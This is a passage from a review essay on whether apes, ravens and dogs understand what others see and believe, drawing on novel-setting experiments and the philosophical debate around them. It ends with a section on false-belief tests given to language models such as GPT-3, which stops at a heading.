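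The chimpanzees looked at the correct toy in about 60% of trials and at the wrong one in about a third, whether they had experienced the opaque mask or the see-through one. When Karg and colleagues scored only the first four trials, as Meltzoff and Brooks had done, the average was 1.69 after the see-through mask and 1.00 after the opaque one, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

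It is hard to say what the chimpanzees failed at. After experience with the opaque mask, they averaged 1.00, against 0.12 for the infants who had tried the opaque blindfold. In an earlier study of zoo chimpanzees that Karg and colleagues cite, the animals followed a person's gaze in about 60% of trials when she looked through a window and about 30% when an opaque barrier stood half a metre from her face. The sanctuary chimpanzees treated both masks like windows. Karg and colleagues suggest that following gaze may be a fast and nearly automatic response in an animal that has to watch for snakes and rivals, and that it takes little effort when the animal only has to turn its head. They also point out that chimpanzees are slow to link colours with outcomes. If either suggestion is right, the task would not detect an ability to learn about others' sight from self-experience, even if chimpanzees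 have it.

Their second experiment therefore returned to competition for food. A human experimenter sat facing the chimpanzee with a box on each side of her, and pulled the food away whenever she could see the animal's hand reaching for it. In training, both boxes had clear lids and she turned towards one of them, so the chimpanzee had to take food from the other. Eighteen of 19 animals learned to do this.

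In the main condition, one box had an opaque lid and the other had a lid of black fly screen. With the lids propped open, the experimenter showed the chimpanzee a peanut behind each. The chimpanzee could see the peanut through the screen but not through the opaque lid. The experimenter then closed both lids. Both now looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the experimenter could still see through the screen. A green frame marked one of the lids. The experimenter looked down at a point midway between the boxes so that her posture gave the chimpanzee no cue, and a barrier hid the chimpanzee's approach.

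The chimpanzees reached into the box with the opaque lid slightly more often than expected by chance (*p* = 0.036). A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this far from chance if only chance were at work, and researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as significant. When the experimenter was out of the room, the animals showed no preference for an opaque lid. This was the only one of the three attempts with chimpanzees that worked, and it used the kind of situation Hare and colleagues had recommended.

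The effect is small. Karg and colleagues report that the animals chose the opaque lid 56% of the time on average, or between 13 and 14 times out of 24, where guessing would give 12. Ten of the 18 animals chose it more than half the time, but no individual did so significantly more often than chance. They did no better when they could see for themselves that the lid on the other box was transparent. This suggests that the task was near the limit of what they could do, which is how Karg and colleagues explain the low scores. It also means that the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference between conditions.

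The design also falls slightly short of Povinelli and Vonk's second condition. The chimpanzee lost its food when it reached under the screen but not when it reached under the opaque lid, so each trial could teach it how the experimenter behaves with each lid. Karg and colleagues found no signs of learning, either from the first session to the second or from the first trial to the last. That is reassuring, though a slow improvement would be hard to detect in a preference this weak. When the experimenter left the room, the chimpanzees chose between an opaque lid and a transparent one, so nobody measured whether they would prefer the opaque lid to the fly screen without a competitor present.

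### A false-belief test for apes

The experiments so far concern only seeing. To combine the novel setting with a false belief, researchers used anticipatory looking, a method designed for children too young to answer questions. The subject watches a film in which an agent is about to search for something, and an eye tracker records where the subject looks just before the agent acts. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* describes the study that made the method known. In it, twenty 25-month-olds watched a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes in front of an agent, and most looked towards where the agent would go if she acted on her false belief.

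That study had two versions of the story, which we'll call watched-move and missed-move, with ten children in each. In the watched-move version, the agent sees the ball go into the first box and then into the second, and misses only its removal from the scene, so she should search the second box. In the missed-move version, she sees the ball go into the first box and misses everything after that, so she should search the first box. In both versions, the ball was last in the second box.

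In 2011, Atsushi Senju, Victoria Southgate and colleagues let 18-month-olds try either an opaque blindfold or a trick one they could see through. All the infants then watched the same film, in which an actor saw an object hidden and put on a blindfold before the object disappeared. Infants who had tried the opaque blindfold looked towards the place where she had last seen the object, as if they expected her to search there, but those who had tried the trick one did not. Both groups saw the same behaviour, so a rule about that behaviour alone would not predict the difference.

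Other laboratories have had trouble replicating results with this method. *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* reviews a series of close replications by Kulke and colleagues. In one, the watched-move version worked at every age, but the missed-move version worked only with young adults. In another, only the watched-move version worked, and in the rest neither did. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* reports two more failures of the missed-move version. In the first, two- to three-year-olds looked no more at the correct door than at the other. In the second, children the same age as those in the original study showed either no preference or a preference for the wrong door, depending on how the researchers measured their gaze.

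Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, mention that children may possibly show this pattern because they simply look at the last place the object was. This habit gives the right answer in the watched-move version and the wrong one in the missed-move version. Senju and colleagues used the watched-move version, but the habit cannot fully explain their result, because it should have affected both groups of infants equally. The more serious problem is that a method that often fails to detect belief tracking in two-year-olds is weak evidence for a claim about 18-month-olds. Meltzoff and Brooks's finding avoids this problem because they measured ordinary gaze-following, but it concerns only what the adult can see.

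Kano and colleagues chose the missed-move version for their apes because it had proved harder to replicate in humans. They tested 47 animals in Japan and Germany: 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans. They randomly assigned each animal to one of two barriers for the self-experience phase. Both barriers were wheeled frames about as tall as a person, covered in white cloth, with red and green tinsel to make them distinctive. The cloth was opaque for 23 apes, while the other 24 had layers of mesh that they could see through from close up. From a distance, the two barriers looked the same.

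An experimenter placed the barrier one or two metres from the ape and, for about five minutes, held up food and other objects beside the barrier and then behind it. She made the same movements with both barriers. The next day, each ape had a one- or two-minute reminder. The experimenter then took the barrier away, and the ape watched the film while sipping juice.

The film shows a quarrel between a man and Kong, an ape-like character. The man wheels in a barrier that looks like the one the watching ape has already encountered. Kong hides an object in one of two boxes while the man watches. The man then hurries behind the barrier, with his legs still showing underneath so that the watching ape will not forget him. Kong moves the object to the other box, takes it out again and leaves with it. The man comes back and reaches towards the midpoint between the boxes for six seconds. The film does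 not show which box he chooses.

An ape that had met the opaque barrier should infer that the man missed what Kong did and still thinks the object is in the first box. An ape that had met the see-through barrier should infer that he watched Kong take it away, in which case there is no reason to expect him to search either box. Kano and colleagues therefore predicted that only the first group would look mainly at the first box. They had two measures. One was which box the ape looked at first. The other compared the time it spent looking at each box:

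(time on first box − time on second box) ÷ (time on both boxes)

The score runs from −1, for an ape that looked only at the second box, to 1, for an ape that looked only at the first. An ape that divided its time equally scores 0.

| Barrier the ape had met | Apes tested | Apes that looked at either box | Looking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 23 | 13 | Longer at the first box than chance would predict (*p* = 0.019) |
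| See-through | 24 | 17 | No reliable preference (*p* = 0.42) |

The most important comparison, between the two groups, was significant for looking time (*p* = 0.033) but not for first looks (*p* = 0.46). The study detected no differences among chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, but it tested so few orangutans that it was unlikely to find any.

These numbers support a cautious yes. Kano and colleagues compared the groups on two measures and found a difference on one. If barriers had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one would give a *p*-value below 0.05 nearly 10% of the time. A common correction for this requires a *p*-value below 0.025, and theirs was 0.033. They argue that looking time is the better measure because it draws on six seconds of behaviour instead of a single glance and has given more consistent results in studies of humans. That is reasonable, but the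 score divides by total looking time, so an ape that glanced briefly at one box and ignored the other gets the same extreme score as an ape that stared at it throughout.

More than a third of the apes looked at neither box, so the looking-time result comes from only 13 apes in one group and 17 in the other. With groups this small, a few apes behaving differently could have changed the outcome. The apes at one of the Japanese sites first did the test with black barriers, which frightened one chimpanzee and were harder to see through. Kano and colleagues switched to white barriers and analysed only the trials that used them. They found that these apes performed much like the others.

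This research group has found twice that apes look where a mistaken agent is likely to search. In 2016, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues showed apes a similar film in which the man left through a door, and the apes looked at the box where he falsely believed the object to be. The apes that had experienced the opaque barrier did the same, and the preference remained when Kano and colleagues excluded the animals that had seen the missed-move version in 2016. There is less support for the finding that this looking depends on each ape's own experience with the barriers, which comes from one comparison of 30 animals.

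Kano and colleagues also addressed some simpler explanations. Heyes had suggested that infants in the study by Senju and colleagues might have found a blindfolded actor less distracting if they had worn the trick blindfold, and so been more likely to notice the toy disappear. An infant who missed its disappearance could look at the old location because it thought the toy was still there. Kano and colleagues checked for this with an eye tracker and found that the two groups of apes had paid equal attention to the barrier and to each movement of the object. Heyes had also wondered whether infants might recognise the blindfold cloth from home, but the apes had not encountered the barrier materials before.

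The man does exactly the same things in front of both groups, so the effect, if real, can't be explained by the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them, at least when "saw" means only that they were facing the thing with no visible obstacle in the way. Kano and colleagues conclude that the apes used their own past experience of seeing or not seeing, but they accept that an ape might instead have learned something about the barrier and lines of sight.

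### Ravens, and the dogs that failed

Ravens hide food and steal one another's stores, so a raven has good reason to care whether a rival can see it. In most experiments on this, the rival is visible, so its head or eyes might serve as a cue. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, removed the rival. They used two rooms separated by a wall with two windows. Each window had a wooden cover with a peephole that the experimenters could open or shut.

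They first gave each raven food while other ravens were next door, with the windows sometimes open and sometimes covered. They then trained each bird to use a peephole. The bird watched through it as a human hid a piece of cheese in the other room, and was then let in to find it. Nine of ten birds learned this, and the tenth was afraid of the holes. In the test, the windows were covered, one peephole was open, and a hidden loudspeaker played the sounds of a raven in the empty room next door.

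The ravens hid their food faster and went back less often to improve the hiding place when the peephole was open than when the windows were covered and the peepholes shut. Both differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and ravens behave the same way when they can see a rival watching. General nervousness is an unlikely explanation, because the birds went back to look at their stores about as often in every condition. They held back only from touching the food, which would have shown a watcher where it was.

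This is an ingenious way to satisfy the second condition. The ravens had never seen another raven at a peephole, and during the test there was no one whose behaviour they could read. It satisfies the first condition less well, because a peephole is a less arbitrary cue than a red bucket. The ravens already knew that another bird could watch them through an open window, and a peephole is a small window. The open peephole also always came with recorded sounds, while the shut peepholes came with live birds, so two things changed at once. Bugnyar and colleagues argue that a strange recording should have made the ravens cautious about everything. That is a fair reply, but playing the recording with the peepholes shut would have settled the question.

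The ravens seem to have understood that an open peephole meant they might be watched, but not to have worked out where they could hide food unseen. A single peephole gives a view of only part of the room, so a raven that had worked out what a rival could see would have hidden its food in the part out of view. On average the birds made 2.78 stores out of view and 1.78 in view, but with nine birds that difference could easily be due to chance.

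Dogs are a useful comparison because they do very well on the ordinary tests. They take account of whether a person's eyes are open, which way she is facing, whether something blocks her view and whether the room is dark. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, gave 92 pet dogs a test with none of these cues. They built two tunnels that differed from outside only in colour, and put a transparent screen in one and an opaque screen in the other. After the dogs had looked at both screens, the experimenters placed the dogs where they could see the tunnels but not the screens inside.

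In the gaze-following version, an experimenter looked through one of the tunnels at a bucket that might contain food. The dogs were no more likely to follow her gaze when the screen was transparent than when it was opaque. In the stealing version, they showed no preference for first taking a forbidden treat from the place hidden from her by the opaque screen.

Lonardo and colleagues also checked that the dogs remembered which tunnel was which, which would have helped in interpreting the chimpanzees' failures. Before the gaze-following test, the experimenter sat out of sight behind the tunnels and made chopping sounds with a knife and board. A dog that wanted to watch had to go to the tunnel with the transparent screen, and 23 of the 32 dogs in that test went there first. The experimenters excluded five others that never looked through it. The remaining dogs knew, as a group, which tunnel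 they could see through, but they did not apply this to the person on the other side. These results fit the behaviour-only account, which predicts success when there is familiar behaviour to go by and failure when there is none.

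## Does a novel setting rule out reasoning about behaviour alone?

The dogs' failure supports the behaviour-only account only if that account predicts failure. Povinelli and Vonk thought it did, writing in 2004 that an animal that relied only on observed behaviour had, by definition, no information that could lead it to the person in the see-through bucket. Andrews replied in 2005 that the animal might well have such information, because it has also observed its own behaviour.

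### What one cannot do in the dark

A chimpanzee with the dark bucket on its head bumps into things and fails to get hold of what it wants. With the see-through bucket on, it walks about and grabs things as usual. It then meets Al, who is wearing a dark bucket, and Penelope, who is wearing a see-through one. If it expects the buckets to affect people as they affected it, it will expect Penelope to be able to do things, such as hand over food, and Al to be helpless. It will therefore beg from Penelope without considering what either of them can see.

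A person can reason from their own case to someone else's without thinking about the other person's mind. Andrews gives the example of a poisonous berry. Someone who eats it alone and falls ill can expect it to make other people ill too, and can predict how they will behave, without having seen anyone else eat one and without any notion of a mental state.

Vonk answered, in correspondence with Andrews, that an opaque bucket does not restrict a chimpanzee's movements, so there is no reason to think the animal would learn anything about what it can't do. Andrews replied that the test would then fail for a different reason. A chimpanzee that can do everything in the opaque bucket has found no connection between seeing and doing, so even if it has a concept of seeing, it has no reason to think that Al can't give it food. Behaviour alone can therefore explain the animal's success if the bucket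 hampers it, and nobody should expect it to succeed otherwise.

The first half of this dilemma is stronger than the second. Captive chimpanzees have begged from people for years. One that has a concept of seeing may already have learned that people respond to the gestures they see, and would need the bucket only to find out which colour blocks sight. *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews, 2016) describes a related point that Povinelli and his colleague Derek Penn made in 2007. They argued that responding to a begging gesture takes more than being able to move. The chimpanzee must therefore realise that the dark visor prevents its wearer from telling what is going on, which would affect anything the wearer did next, and that another wearer would be in the same condition.

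But this describes a chimpanzee that reasons well. A chimpanzee could also go straight from "I was useless in this bucket" to "he will be useless in it". It would beg from the same person, and the experimenter would record the same success. Andrews repeated her objection in 2016, and it still seems right when applied to the bucket test.

The clumsiness explanation has much less force against the later experiments. The apes that Kano and colleagues tested wore nothing over their eyes, and they could do the same things with either barrier. The two groups differed in what they had been able to see, so a memory of being clumsy cannot explain why they later looked at different places.

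### What gets in the way

In 2009 the philosopher Robert Lurz published an objection that does apply to barriers. Suppose an ape thinks of others only in terms of whether there is a clear line between their eyes and an object. In the self-experience phase, it learns whether the new barrier interrupts such a line. When it watches the film, it applies what it has known for years about how agents behave when something interrupts the line. According to Kano and colleagues, this would require the rule that agents search for an object in the last place to which they had a line of sight, allowing for what the ape has learned about the barrier.

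Povinelli and Vonk's two conditions don't rule out reasoning about behaviour alone. Even if the barrier's appearance is arbitrary and the ape has never seen anyone near it, only the barrier is new. The ape already knows the rule from its experience with walls and tree trunks.

Lurz argues that an animal could know what interrupts a line of sight without any idea of sight, as Roche reports in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*. Suppose an ape remembers a banana behind a screen. If it looks at the screen and sees the banana, it puts the screen in one category. If it sees only the screen, it puts it in another, which contains the opaque barriers. Sorting screens this way requires the ape to see, but not to think about seeing. The ape can then expect a rival with a screen from the second category in front of him to ignore the banana, because rivals behind walls have done so before.

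Kano and colleagues accept that their apes may have done something like this, but they defend their interpretation in two ways. First, both groups watched the same film, which counts against the familiar rule that agents search where they last saw a thing, but not against the amended rule. Second, they draw on Meltzoff and Brooks, who argued that infants in the blindfold study learned a "psychological affordance". On this view, the infants learned how the blindfold affected their own experience, not just a physical fact about cloth, and applied this to someone else.

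The second defence is better. A mesh barrier would stop a hand or a banana as well as the opaque one does. The two differed in whether the ape could see through them, so whatever it used when it watched the film must have come from its own experience of seeing. Still, an ape can learn something by seeing without storing it as a fact about seeing. Kano and colleagues conclude only that their findings count against the straightforward version of the behaviour-rule account.

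### Mirrors and lenses

One way forward is to use a mirror, which lets someone see a thing without a direct line of sight to it. Lurz, Carla Krachun and colleagues tried this with chimpanzees in 2018, in an experiment that Povinelli describes and criticises. A person sat out of the chimpanzee's reach with her back to the animal, and the researchers counted its begging gestures. In one condition, a mirror showed her face looking back at the chimpanzee. In another, a photograph of her face replaced the mirror. In a third, she looked over her shoulder.

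The chimpanzees begged more in the mirror and shoulder conditions than in the photograph condition. Lurz and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees were reasoning about seeing and not just about direct lines. They thought it implausible that the chimpanzees were instead using a rule about lines that bounce off mirrors, because the animals had never had the chance to learn that people who face them in a mirror hand over food.

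Povinelli replies that the chimpanzees did not need a rule about mirrors. A reflected face has depth and looks real, much like a face turned over a shoulder, while a photograph is flat. Animals respond more to realistic stimuli, and he expects the chimpanzees would also beg less from a cardboard cut-out than from a person. He argues that the experiment supports reasoning about seeing only if one assumes that the chimpanzees already connect the reflection with the woman because they understand that she can see in a mirror, which is what the experiment was supposed to show. He adds that better photographs would not help, because if they were realistic enough, the chimpanzees would beg from them as often as from the reflection.

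His main criticism is convincing, and the optics of mirrors make the problem worse. If a chimpanzee can see a person's eyes in a mirror, the person can see the chimpanzee's eyes too. A chimpanzee that simply begs from any lifelike face looking at it will therefore respond correctly to every mirror. The remark about photographs is weaker, because experimenters could make the images equally realistic and use coloured frames, whose meaning the chimpanzee had already learned, to show which was a reflection. But that would be another novel-setting test, and the same argument about lines of sight would apply.

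Lurz and Krachun had earlier proposed a different solution, using illusions. In their design, as Roche describes it, a chimpanzee and a human take turns choosing between two transparent containers, one with a large grape in it and one with a small grape. In practice rounds, the human always picks the larger grape when choosing first. Then, while the chimpanzee watches and the human is out of the room, the experimenters put the large grape in a container that makes things look smaller and the small grape in one that makes things look bigger.

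A chimpanzee that understands appearances should take the shrinking container when it chooses first, and look towards the magnifying one when the human chooses first. Lurz and Krachun argued that a chimpanzee without any grasp of other minds could not produce this pattern, because it would use the same judgement of which grape was larger to make its own choice and to predict the human's.

Roche argues that a chimpanzee could pass this test through introspection, the ability to detect its own mental states, without attributing any to the human. In the practice rounds, the human took the larger grape, which also looked larger to the chimpanzee. A chimpanzee that notices how things look to it could therefore have learned the second lesson, "he takes whichever looks larger to me". With the distorting containers, it would take the grape it knows to be larger and expect the human to take the one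 that looks larger.

The experimenters could let the human watch the grapes going in. A chimpanzee that considers the human's point of view should then expect him not to be fooled, while one that relies on how the containers look to itself should still expect him to choose the magnifying one. But to predict that the human won't be fooled, the chimpanzee must attribute beliefs as well as appearances, and the original experiment was meant to require attributing only appearances. Roche suspects that other changes to the experiment will have the same problem, and that any test able to separate the accounts will be too complicated to be practical.

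Halina (2013), in *The Role of Visual Perspective Taking in Great Ape Social Cognition*, finds a similar gap in another of Lurz's designs, in which a chimpanzee must predict which of two equally large bananas a rival will go for. The rival sees one banana through a magnifying barrier and the other through a shrinking one. The chimpanzee may remember that it first mistook both barriers for ordinary glass. As in the poisonous berry case, it can then expect a rival new to the barriers to do what it would have done at that point, which is to go for the banana that looks bigger.

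Roche's objection is weaker against the bucket test than against the grape test. In the grape test, practice rounds taught the chimpanzee to connect its own view with the human's choices. In the self-experience phase of a novel-setting test like the bucket test, nobody else uses the object, so the chimpanzee would need to have learned the connection somewhere else.

### Povinelli changes his mind

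As he followed these debates, Povinelli became "far less sanguine" about the experiments he and Vonk had proposed. By 2020 he thought no test of this kind could work, because of what he calls the asymmetric dependency problem.

The problem concerns two kinds of representation. First-order representations stand for things an animal can perceive and the relations among them, such as a face turned towards food. They can be quite abstract, so a chimpanzee that has raked in a red apple with one stick will also rake in a green apple with a thicker one. Higher-order representations stand for things no one can perceive, such as beliefs, desires, weight and gravity.

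Higher-order representations depend on first-order ones, but not vice versa. Povinelli claims that first-order representations are enough on their own to produce every response these experiments measure, so the experiments provide no unique evidence for higher-order ones. He does not say that higher-order representations do nothing in people or animals.

This is close to the 2003 argument, but without the exception for novel settings. Povinelli says an experimenter needs materials familiar enough for the animal to make sense of the task but strange enough that its first-order knowledge gives no answer, and that nobody has a principle for finding that balance. He concludes that stimuli are "never novel in ways that matter to the debate". When Povinelli lectured on this in Salzburg, Tomasello interrupted to say that his chimpanzees had never seen the small transparent barriers before, and asked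 how they could have a representation of them. Povinelli thinks this misses the point because the representations are abstract, so a chimpanzee that can open a pecan has some idea of what to do with a walnut.

Povinelli holds that an animal's first trial is no better than its twenty-second as evidence of higher-order reasoning, because first-order reasoning could produce the response on either trial. The animal's first choices still show that it did not learn the answer during the test.

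### The check applied to the apes

Povinelli turns the argument into a seven-step check that a critic can apply to an experiment. First, the critic lists everything the animal must keep track of, without using mental terms. Second, the critic identifies any unstated assumptions that already credit the animal with ideas about minds. Third and fourth, the critic describes the measured responses and the control conditions in the same non-mental terms. Fifth, the critic lists where the animal could have met such relations before, in training, in daily life or through evolution. Sixth, the critic builds the best argument from all this to the researchers' conclusion. Seventh, the critic deletes every higher-order representation from that argument and checks whether what remains can explain the results.

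Henley and Povinelli (2020), in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*, apply it to the false-belief test that Kano and colleagues gave to apes. They work through the reasoning of an ape that had experienced the see-through barrier and leave readers to adapt it to the opaque one. The table simplifies their version and adds the opaque case.

| See-through barrier | Opaque barrier | Seventh step |
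|---|---|---|
| It does not block off things behind it from things in front | It does block them off | Keep |
| It is see-through | It is not see-through | Delete |
| It is now over there, with the man behind it | The same | Keep |
| I cannot see the man at the moment | The same | Delete |
| It does not block the man off from what happens on the other side | It does block him off | Keep |
| He can see where the object goes | He cannot see where the object goes | Delete |
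| He will go to the last place where the object was put | He will go to the last place it was put before the barrier blocked him off | Keep, without any mention of what he saw |

The remaining lines still lead to a prediction, so Henley and Povinelli conclude that the apes had no need to represent seeing. They regard the fifth line as crucial because the ape can no longer tell by looking during the film whether the barrier blocks anything, so on any account it must remember. They argue that once Kano and colleagues grant this memory, supposing that the ape also represents the man as seeing adds nothing to the prediction.

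The last line for the see-through barrier is wrong about the film. Kong takes the object away at the end, so a man who had seen this would have no reason to go to either box. The mistake is easy to fix, since the ape could just as well reason that the man will go wherever the object has gone.

Henley and Povinelli also offer a hypothetical comparison in which the apes see objects pass behind a frame with no cloth in it. The experimenter turns the frame edge-on, so that the apes can't see the gap, and a man stands on one side of the frame with a banana on the other. An ape would not need to think about seeing to know that nothing separates the man from the banana.

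This is true of the empty frame, which the man could put his arm through, but the mesh is different because it blocks everything except sight. An ape that treats the mesh as no obstacle must have a category that depends on what can be seen through a thing. Henley and Povinelli admit in a footnote that the notion of not blocking something off "requires some work". Lurz's way of sorting screens partly explains this notion without any concept of seeing, so the objection survives, but the example of the frame makes it look simpler than it is.

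The seventh step has a larger weakness. If a critic may suppose that the animal has a direct route from what it perceives to what it predicts, that explanation is always available, like the function *h* in the original argument. Povinelli reports that he knows of no experiment that survives the check, but it is hard to see how one could. The first five steps are useful because they require researchers to say what the animal must already know and the critic to say where it could have learned it.

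### Explaining instead of predicting

Povinelli's argument covers experiments in which an animal has to predict others' behaviour or its consequences. Andrews had already proposed abandoning such experiments. She thinks people seldom predict one another's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. If you are told that a family is very pious, you can predict that they will say a prayer before dinner without considering what any of them believes. We also make predictions by generalising from our own habits or from the situation. In her view, we attribute mental states mainly to explain behaviour, especially behaviour that surprises us.

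Her alternative is to surprise the chimpanzee. The animal first gets used to a bucket with a see-through visor. The experimenter then secretly swaps it for one that looks the same but is opaque, and another chimpanzee puts it on and starts behaving oddly. If the first chimpanzee examines the bucket, it may be trying to find out whether the other could see.

The animal might also just be looking for something wrong with the bucket. Two of Andrews's students raised this objection, and she accepts that the test could not settle the question alone, but hopes it would add to the other evidence. However, an animal with no idea of seeing might also examine a faulty object, so a positive result would give her interpretation little support. Povinelli's argument, as stated, does not apply to her proposal, but the proposal has the same difficulty, because the experimenter still has to infer a thought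 from an action that could have another cause.

### Can anything count?

Povinelli and Henley (2020) later studied chimpanzees pulling in food with ropes. In *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to ...*, they argue that first-order reasoning explains their results and would have explained "any possible pattern of results". The study concerned physical objects, but they apply the lesson to all experiments on higher-order reasoning in animals. If they are right, there was no point in running these experiments, though a standard that no possible result could meet may be a bad one.

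Andrews suspected this in 2005, because the same standard would disqualify the tests psychologists give children. A child can pass the Maxi test by using the rule that people look for things where they left them. She adds that a child could learn this rule from its own searches, without watching anyone else search, so an unfamiliar setting would not rule it out. She argues that if the test is some evidence that children understand minds, a parallel test should be some evidence that chimpanzees do too.

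The comparison is fair, but it supports the case for theory of mind in chimpanzees less than it seems to. As Andrews herself says, psychologists have never had to rely on one test for children, because children also talk about what people think and want. Her argument shows that no single test could establish that children have a theory of mind, so it is unreasonable to demand such a test for apes.

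Halina (2015) goes further in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* ("mindreading" means attributing mental states). She thinks Povinelli has rediscovered what the philosopher Carl Hempel called the theoretician's dilemma. If a theory succeeds in using something unobservable to connect one observation with another, we can state the connection directly and leave the unobservable thing out. For example, we could say that iron filings form curved lines near certain metal bars without mentioning a magnetic field. Few physicists would give up magnetic fields for this reason. Hempel thought we should judge theories by their other merits, and Halina thinks psychologists should do the same.

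Halina thinks researchers already use a sound method. They change whether someone can see while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Something visible always changes too, such as the position of a head or a barrier, so they also vary how they block the person's view. If a chimpanzee responds in the same way to a turned back, closed eyes and an opaque barrier, the common factor is that the person can't see. Halina points out that Penn and Povinelli themselves agreed in 2007 that grouping different-looking behaviours by the mental state behind them would count as representing that state.

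Povinelli objects that Halina, like other critics, mistakes his view for a kind of behaviourism. He is right, but his reply does not answer the argument from Hempel.

A better reply is that Hempel's dilemma is about whether scientists should include unobservable things in their theories. The behaviour-only account and the mental-state account both do, since both posit representations in the chimpanzee's head. They differ over which representations are there. That is a question of fact, and one answer could be wrong even if nobody can tell from behaviour. Halina's cases also have more in common than a lack of seeing, because all of them lack a clear line from open eyes to the object.

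So Povinelli's problem is more specific than Halina allows, but she is right that it doesn't justify his demand. We rarely accept a scientific claim because a single experiment ruled out every alternative. If two accounts predict the same result equally well, that result gives no reason to prefer either, and we need to find out whether their predictions differ in other cases.

There may also be a third account. Kano and colleagues discuss a proposal by Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill, who think that infants and adults have a minimal system for tracking others. It records which objects have been in someone's field of view and where that person last encountered each one. This is enough to predict where someone who is wrong about an object's location will search, but not how someone who has mistaken one object for another will act. An ape with such a system would represent more than behaviour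 but less than belief. Kano and colleagues recommend tests in which an agent is wrong about what an object is, which could distinguish this system from one that represents beliefs.

### Weighing many results

Andrews compares the dispute with the old philosophical problem of how we know that other people have minds. We have no proof that they do, but hardly anyone is troubled by this, because the best explanation of everything people do is that they have minds. She thinks we should decide about chimpanzees the same way, from the whole body of evidence. Roche agrees, citing Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers, who list the criteria: simplicity, accurate prediction, how much a theory explains, how well it fits with other theories, and how fruitful it is for research.

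Povinelli replies that if many results that are merely consistent with theory of mind are good enough, then field observations were already good enough and the experiments were unnecessary. This does not follow. A field observation is usually consistent with many explanations, and experiments have improved the evidence by eliminating some of them, even if it is still not conclusive. For instance, the transparent barrier in the food-competition experiments eliminated the idea that chimpanzees just like food beside barriers.

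The failed tests also count as evidence. Chimpanzees failed with the visors and the masks, and dogs failed with the tunnels, as the original behaviour-only account predicts. Defenders of the mental-state account have to add that the tasks were confusing or too artificial, which may be true but makes their explanation less simple. The novel-setting evidence in their favour is a small preference in one food-competition test and the looking times of 30 apes. The range of successful experiments on seeing in familiar settings makes the mental-state account a serious contender and perhaps the better one, but the novel-setting results do not yet add much support.

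Halina argues that the behaviour-only account is unfruitful because it makes no new predictions. Its defenders wait for an experiment on what chimpanzees know about minds and then propose a rule to match. This is often true, though Povinelli's ranked rules for begging were an exception.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has proposed a way to make the two accounts predict different things. Andrews explains it in her 2016 article. It uses two tasks from the competition experiments, in which chimpanzees chose an opaque tunnel over a clear one and a silent door over a noisy one. Suppose that each chimpanzee does both in quick succession. Let *T* mean that it chooses the opaque tunnel and *D* that it chooses the silent door. If it has a separate rule for each task, then once we know the situation it is in, its choice of tunnel tells us nothing more about its choice of door:

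P(*D* | *T*) = P(*D*)

If both choices depend on the same idea, such as that the competitor might notice, then a chimpanzee that has just used that idea in one task is more likely to use it in the other, so P(*D* | *T*) is greater than P(*D*).

Andrews doubts that this would separate the accounts. A chimpanzee could unite the two tasks under the idea of being detected, which need not be a mental idea, since litmus paper detects acid. Such a chimpanzee would think that it had got food when it was not detected, whether because it hid behind a rock or because it kept quiet, and would choose both the opaque tunnel and the silent door. A positive correlation would count against separate rules, but not against a single general idea about behaviour. The correlation could also arise because a hungry or attentive chimpanzee will probably do better at both tasks. To see whether it is specific to tasks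 about other minds, the experimenters would need a third task of similar difficulty with no competitor.

Andrews also considers applying Sober's method to the goggles. Chimpanzees would learn about one pair by wearing it, and about another by watching people wearing it walk into walls. If the original behaviour-only account is right, they should succeed only with the second pair. She expects her own objection to undermine this test too, because an animal could learn what it can't do while wearing the first pair.

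Andrews's version of the behaviour-only account can, however, be tested. If chimpanzees avoid begging from someone in dark goggles because they were helpless when wearing the goggles themselves, then those that stumbled about in them should do much better in the test than those that sat still and found only that they could see nothing. If both groups did equally well, that would count against Andrews's explanation but not Lurz's. To test Lurz's, experimenters would need to vary what the chimpanzees had learned about barriers and about how others behave around them.

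## How well do language models do on false-belief tests, and which cues could explain it?

Language models are in one respect easier to test than chimpanzees, because an experimenter can give a model hundreds of versions of a story and reset it after each one, so that it learns nothing from earlier versions. The experimenter can also change a single sentence between versions. The early studies used such changes to remove some of the learned cues in a plain false-belief story.

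### GPT-3 and the balanced stories

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) investigates how much of people's ability to reason about beliefs could come from exposure to language. GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's best models, was a useful comparison because it had learned from more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime and from almost nothing else.

The study used 12 new stories, each written in 16 versions. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna later moves it to a basket. In half the versions Sean is out of the room during the move, and in the other half he watches the move and then leaves. The versions also differ in which place the text names first, which it names last, and whether the final sentence begins "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". Every version names each place twice.

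Trott and colleagues then compared the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to the two places as the next word:

log *P*(original place) − log *P*(new place)

A positive result means that the model favours the original place, which is correct only if Sean missed the move. GPT-3 favoured the correct place in 74.5% of the passages, while people who filled in the same blank were correct 82.7% of the time.

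Human accuracy depends on which participants are counted. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online and kept 613, excluding the others mostly because they failed a check on where the object was at the start and the end. Among everyone who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's 74.5%. Trott and colleagues prefer the higher figure from the 613 because most wrong answers to the check named neither place, which suggests that those people were not paying attention. That seems right, but GPT-3 failed the same check on 14% of items and its 74.5% is a raw score, so comparing it with the higher human figure may exaggerate the gap.

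Because of the balancing, a model that always chose the original place, the place named first or the place named last would score exactly 50%. GPT-3 scored higher, but it leaned towards the original place when the passage named that place first and when the final sentence contained "thinks". The design does not remove at least one cue. In the story about Sean, only the version in which he misses the move contains the phrase "While he is away", and only the other version has him watching Anna. A model that relied on those words alone would get both versions right.

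### Kosinski's sixteen questions

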